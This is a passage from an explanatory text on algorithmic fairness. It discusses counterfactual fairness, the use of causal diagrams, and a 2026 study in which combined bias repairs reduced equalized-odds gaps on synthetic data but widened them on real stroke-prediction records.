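Causal methods are meant to account for how the records came about, which the statistical tests leave out. An analyst draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and decides which routes from group membership to the decision are acceptable. At Berkeley, one possible route led directly from an applicant's sex to the admission decision, and another went through the choice of department. Counterfactual fairness, a well-known causal condition, requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group.

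Such a diagram distinguishes the profiling world from the income world, because only the income world has an arrow from income to repayment. An experiment could test whether income causes repayment by giving randomly chosen borrowers extra income and checking whether they repay more often. Without an experiment or other outside evidence, the analyst has to assume that the arrow is there. The same is true of the training program, where the data fit both a diagram with prejudiced assessors and one with poor schools.

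The counterfactual question can also be ambiguous when it concerns race. It can ask how an employer would respond to the same résumé with a different name, or what the applicant's record would contain if they had grown up with another group's schools and neighborhoods. Changing the name on a résumé answers only the first question, which is enough to detect unfairness in the system. Detecting unfairness in the world requires an answer to the second, which is much harder to get.

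The best causal evidence in the earlier cases came from comparisons in which very little changed, such as the résumés with swapped names and the health algorithm with a new label. Each comparison provided fairly clear evidence about one step in the process but did not test the others.

### Combining repairs

If unfairness has several sources, using several repairs seems sensible. In *FairSelect*, Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026) tested this idea with a toolkit of repairs that change the training data, the training process or the finished model's output. They first used synthetic datasets, each with a known bias that matched a particular repair. Then they used real records to predict strokes within two years among 11,160 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. They measured the equalized-odds gap, which is zero when subgroups defined by race and sex have equal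 error rates.

| | Single repairs | Combined repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data: average change in the gap | −0.018 | −0.033 |
| Stroke data: average change in the gap | +0.072 | +0.163 |
| Stroke data: runs that reduced the gap | 22.3% | 26.2% |
| Stroke data: average change in AUC | −0.011 | −0.048 |

Repairs usually helped when the researchers had added a bias chosen to suit the repair. On the real stroke records, about three in four runs failed to reduce the gap, and combining repairs made the average result worse. One likely reason is that nobody knew which biases they contained. The patients used for testing also came from different states and later years than those used for training, and more of them were Black, so a repair fitted to one population had to work in another, as in Amsterdam.

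Some combinations did reduce the gap. In a random forest, a type of model, reweighting the records and training on samples balanced by group cut it from 0.063 to 0.014, with almost no loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but it was among the best results of many attempts, and the subgroups were small. The test data included 679 Black patients. If strokes were as common among them as among the other patients, about 100 had one, or roughly 50 of each sex. With so few cases, a true positive rate can easily be off by seven percentage points by chance, which is more than the improvement. A hospital would need to confirm the result on new patients before relying on it.

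The average gap can also obscure harm that a fairness correction does to particular subgroups. Baumann found that, in some cases, rules meant to make decisions fairer left certain subgroups significantly worse off. Souligne and colleagues report results for combinations of race and sex, which makes some of this harm easier to notice, but a developer would have to repeat the comparison for age, disability and any other characteristic that matters.

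Even if these repairs work together, they cover only the training data, the model and its output. In a hospital, doctors would still decide how to act on each predicted risk, and they might respond differently to two patients with the same score.
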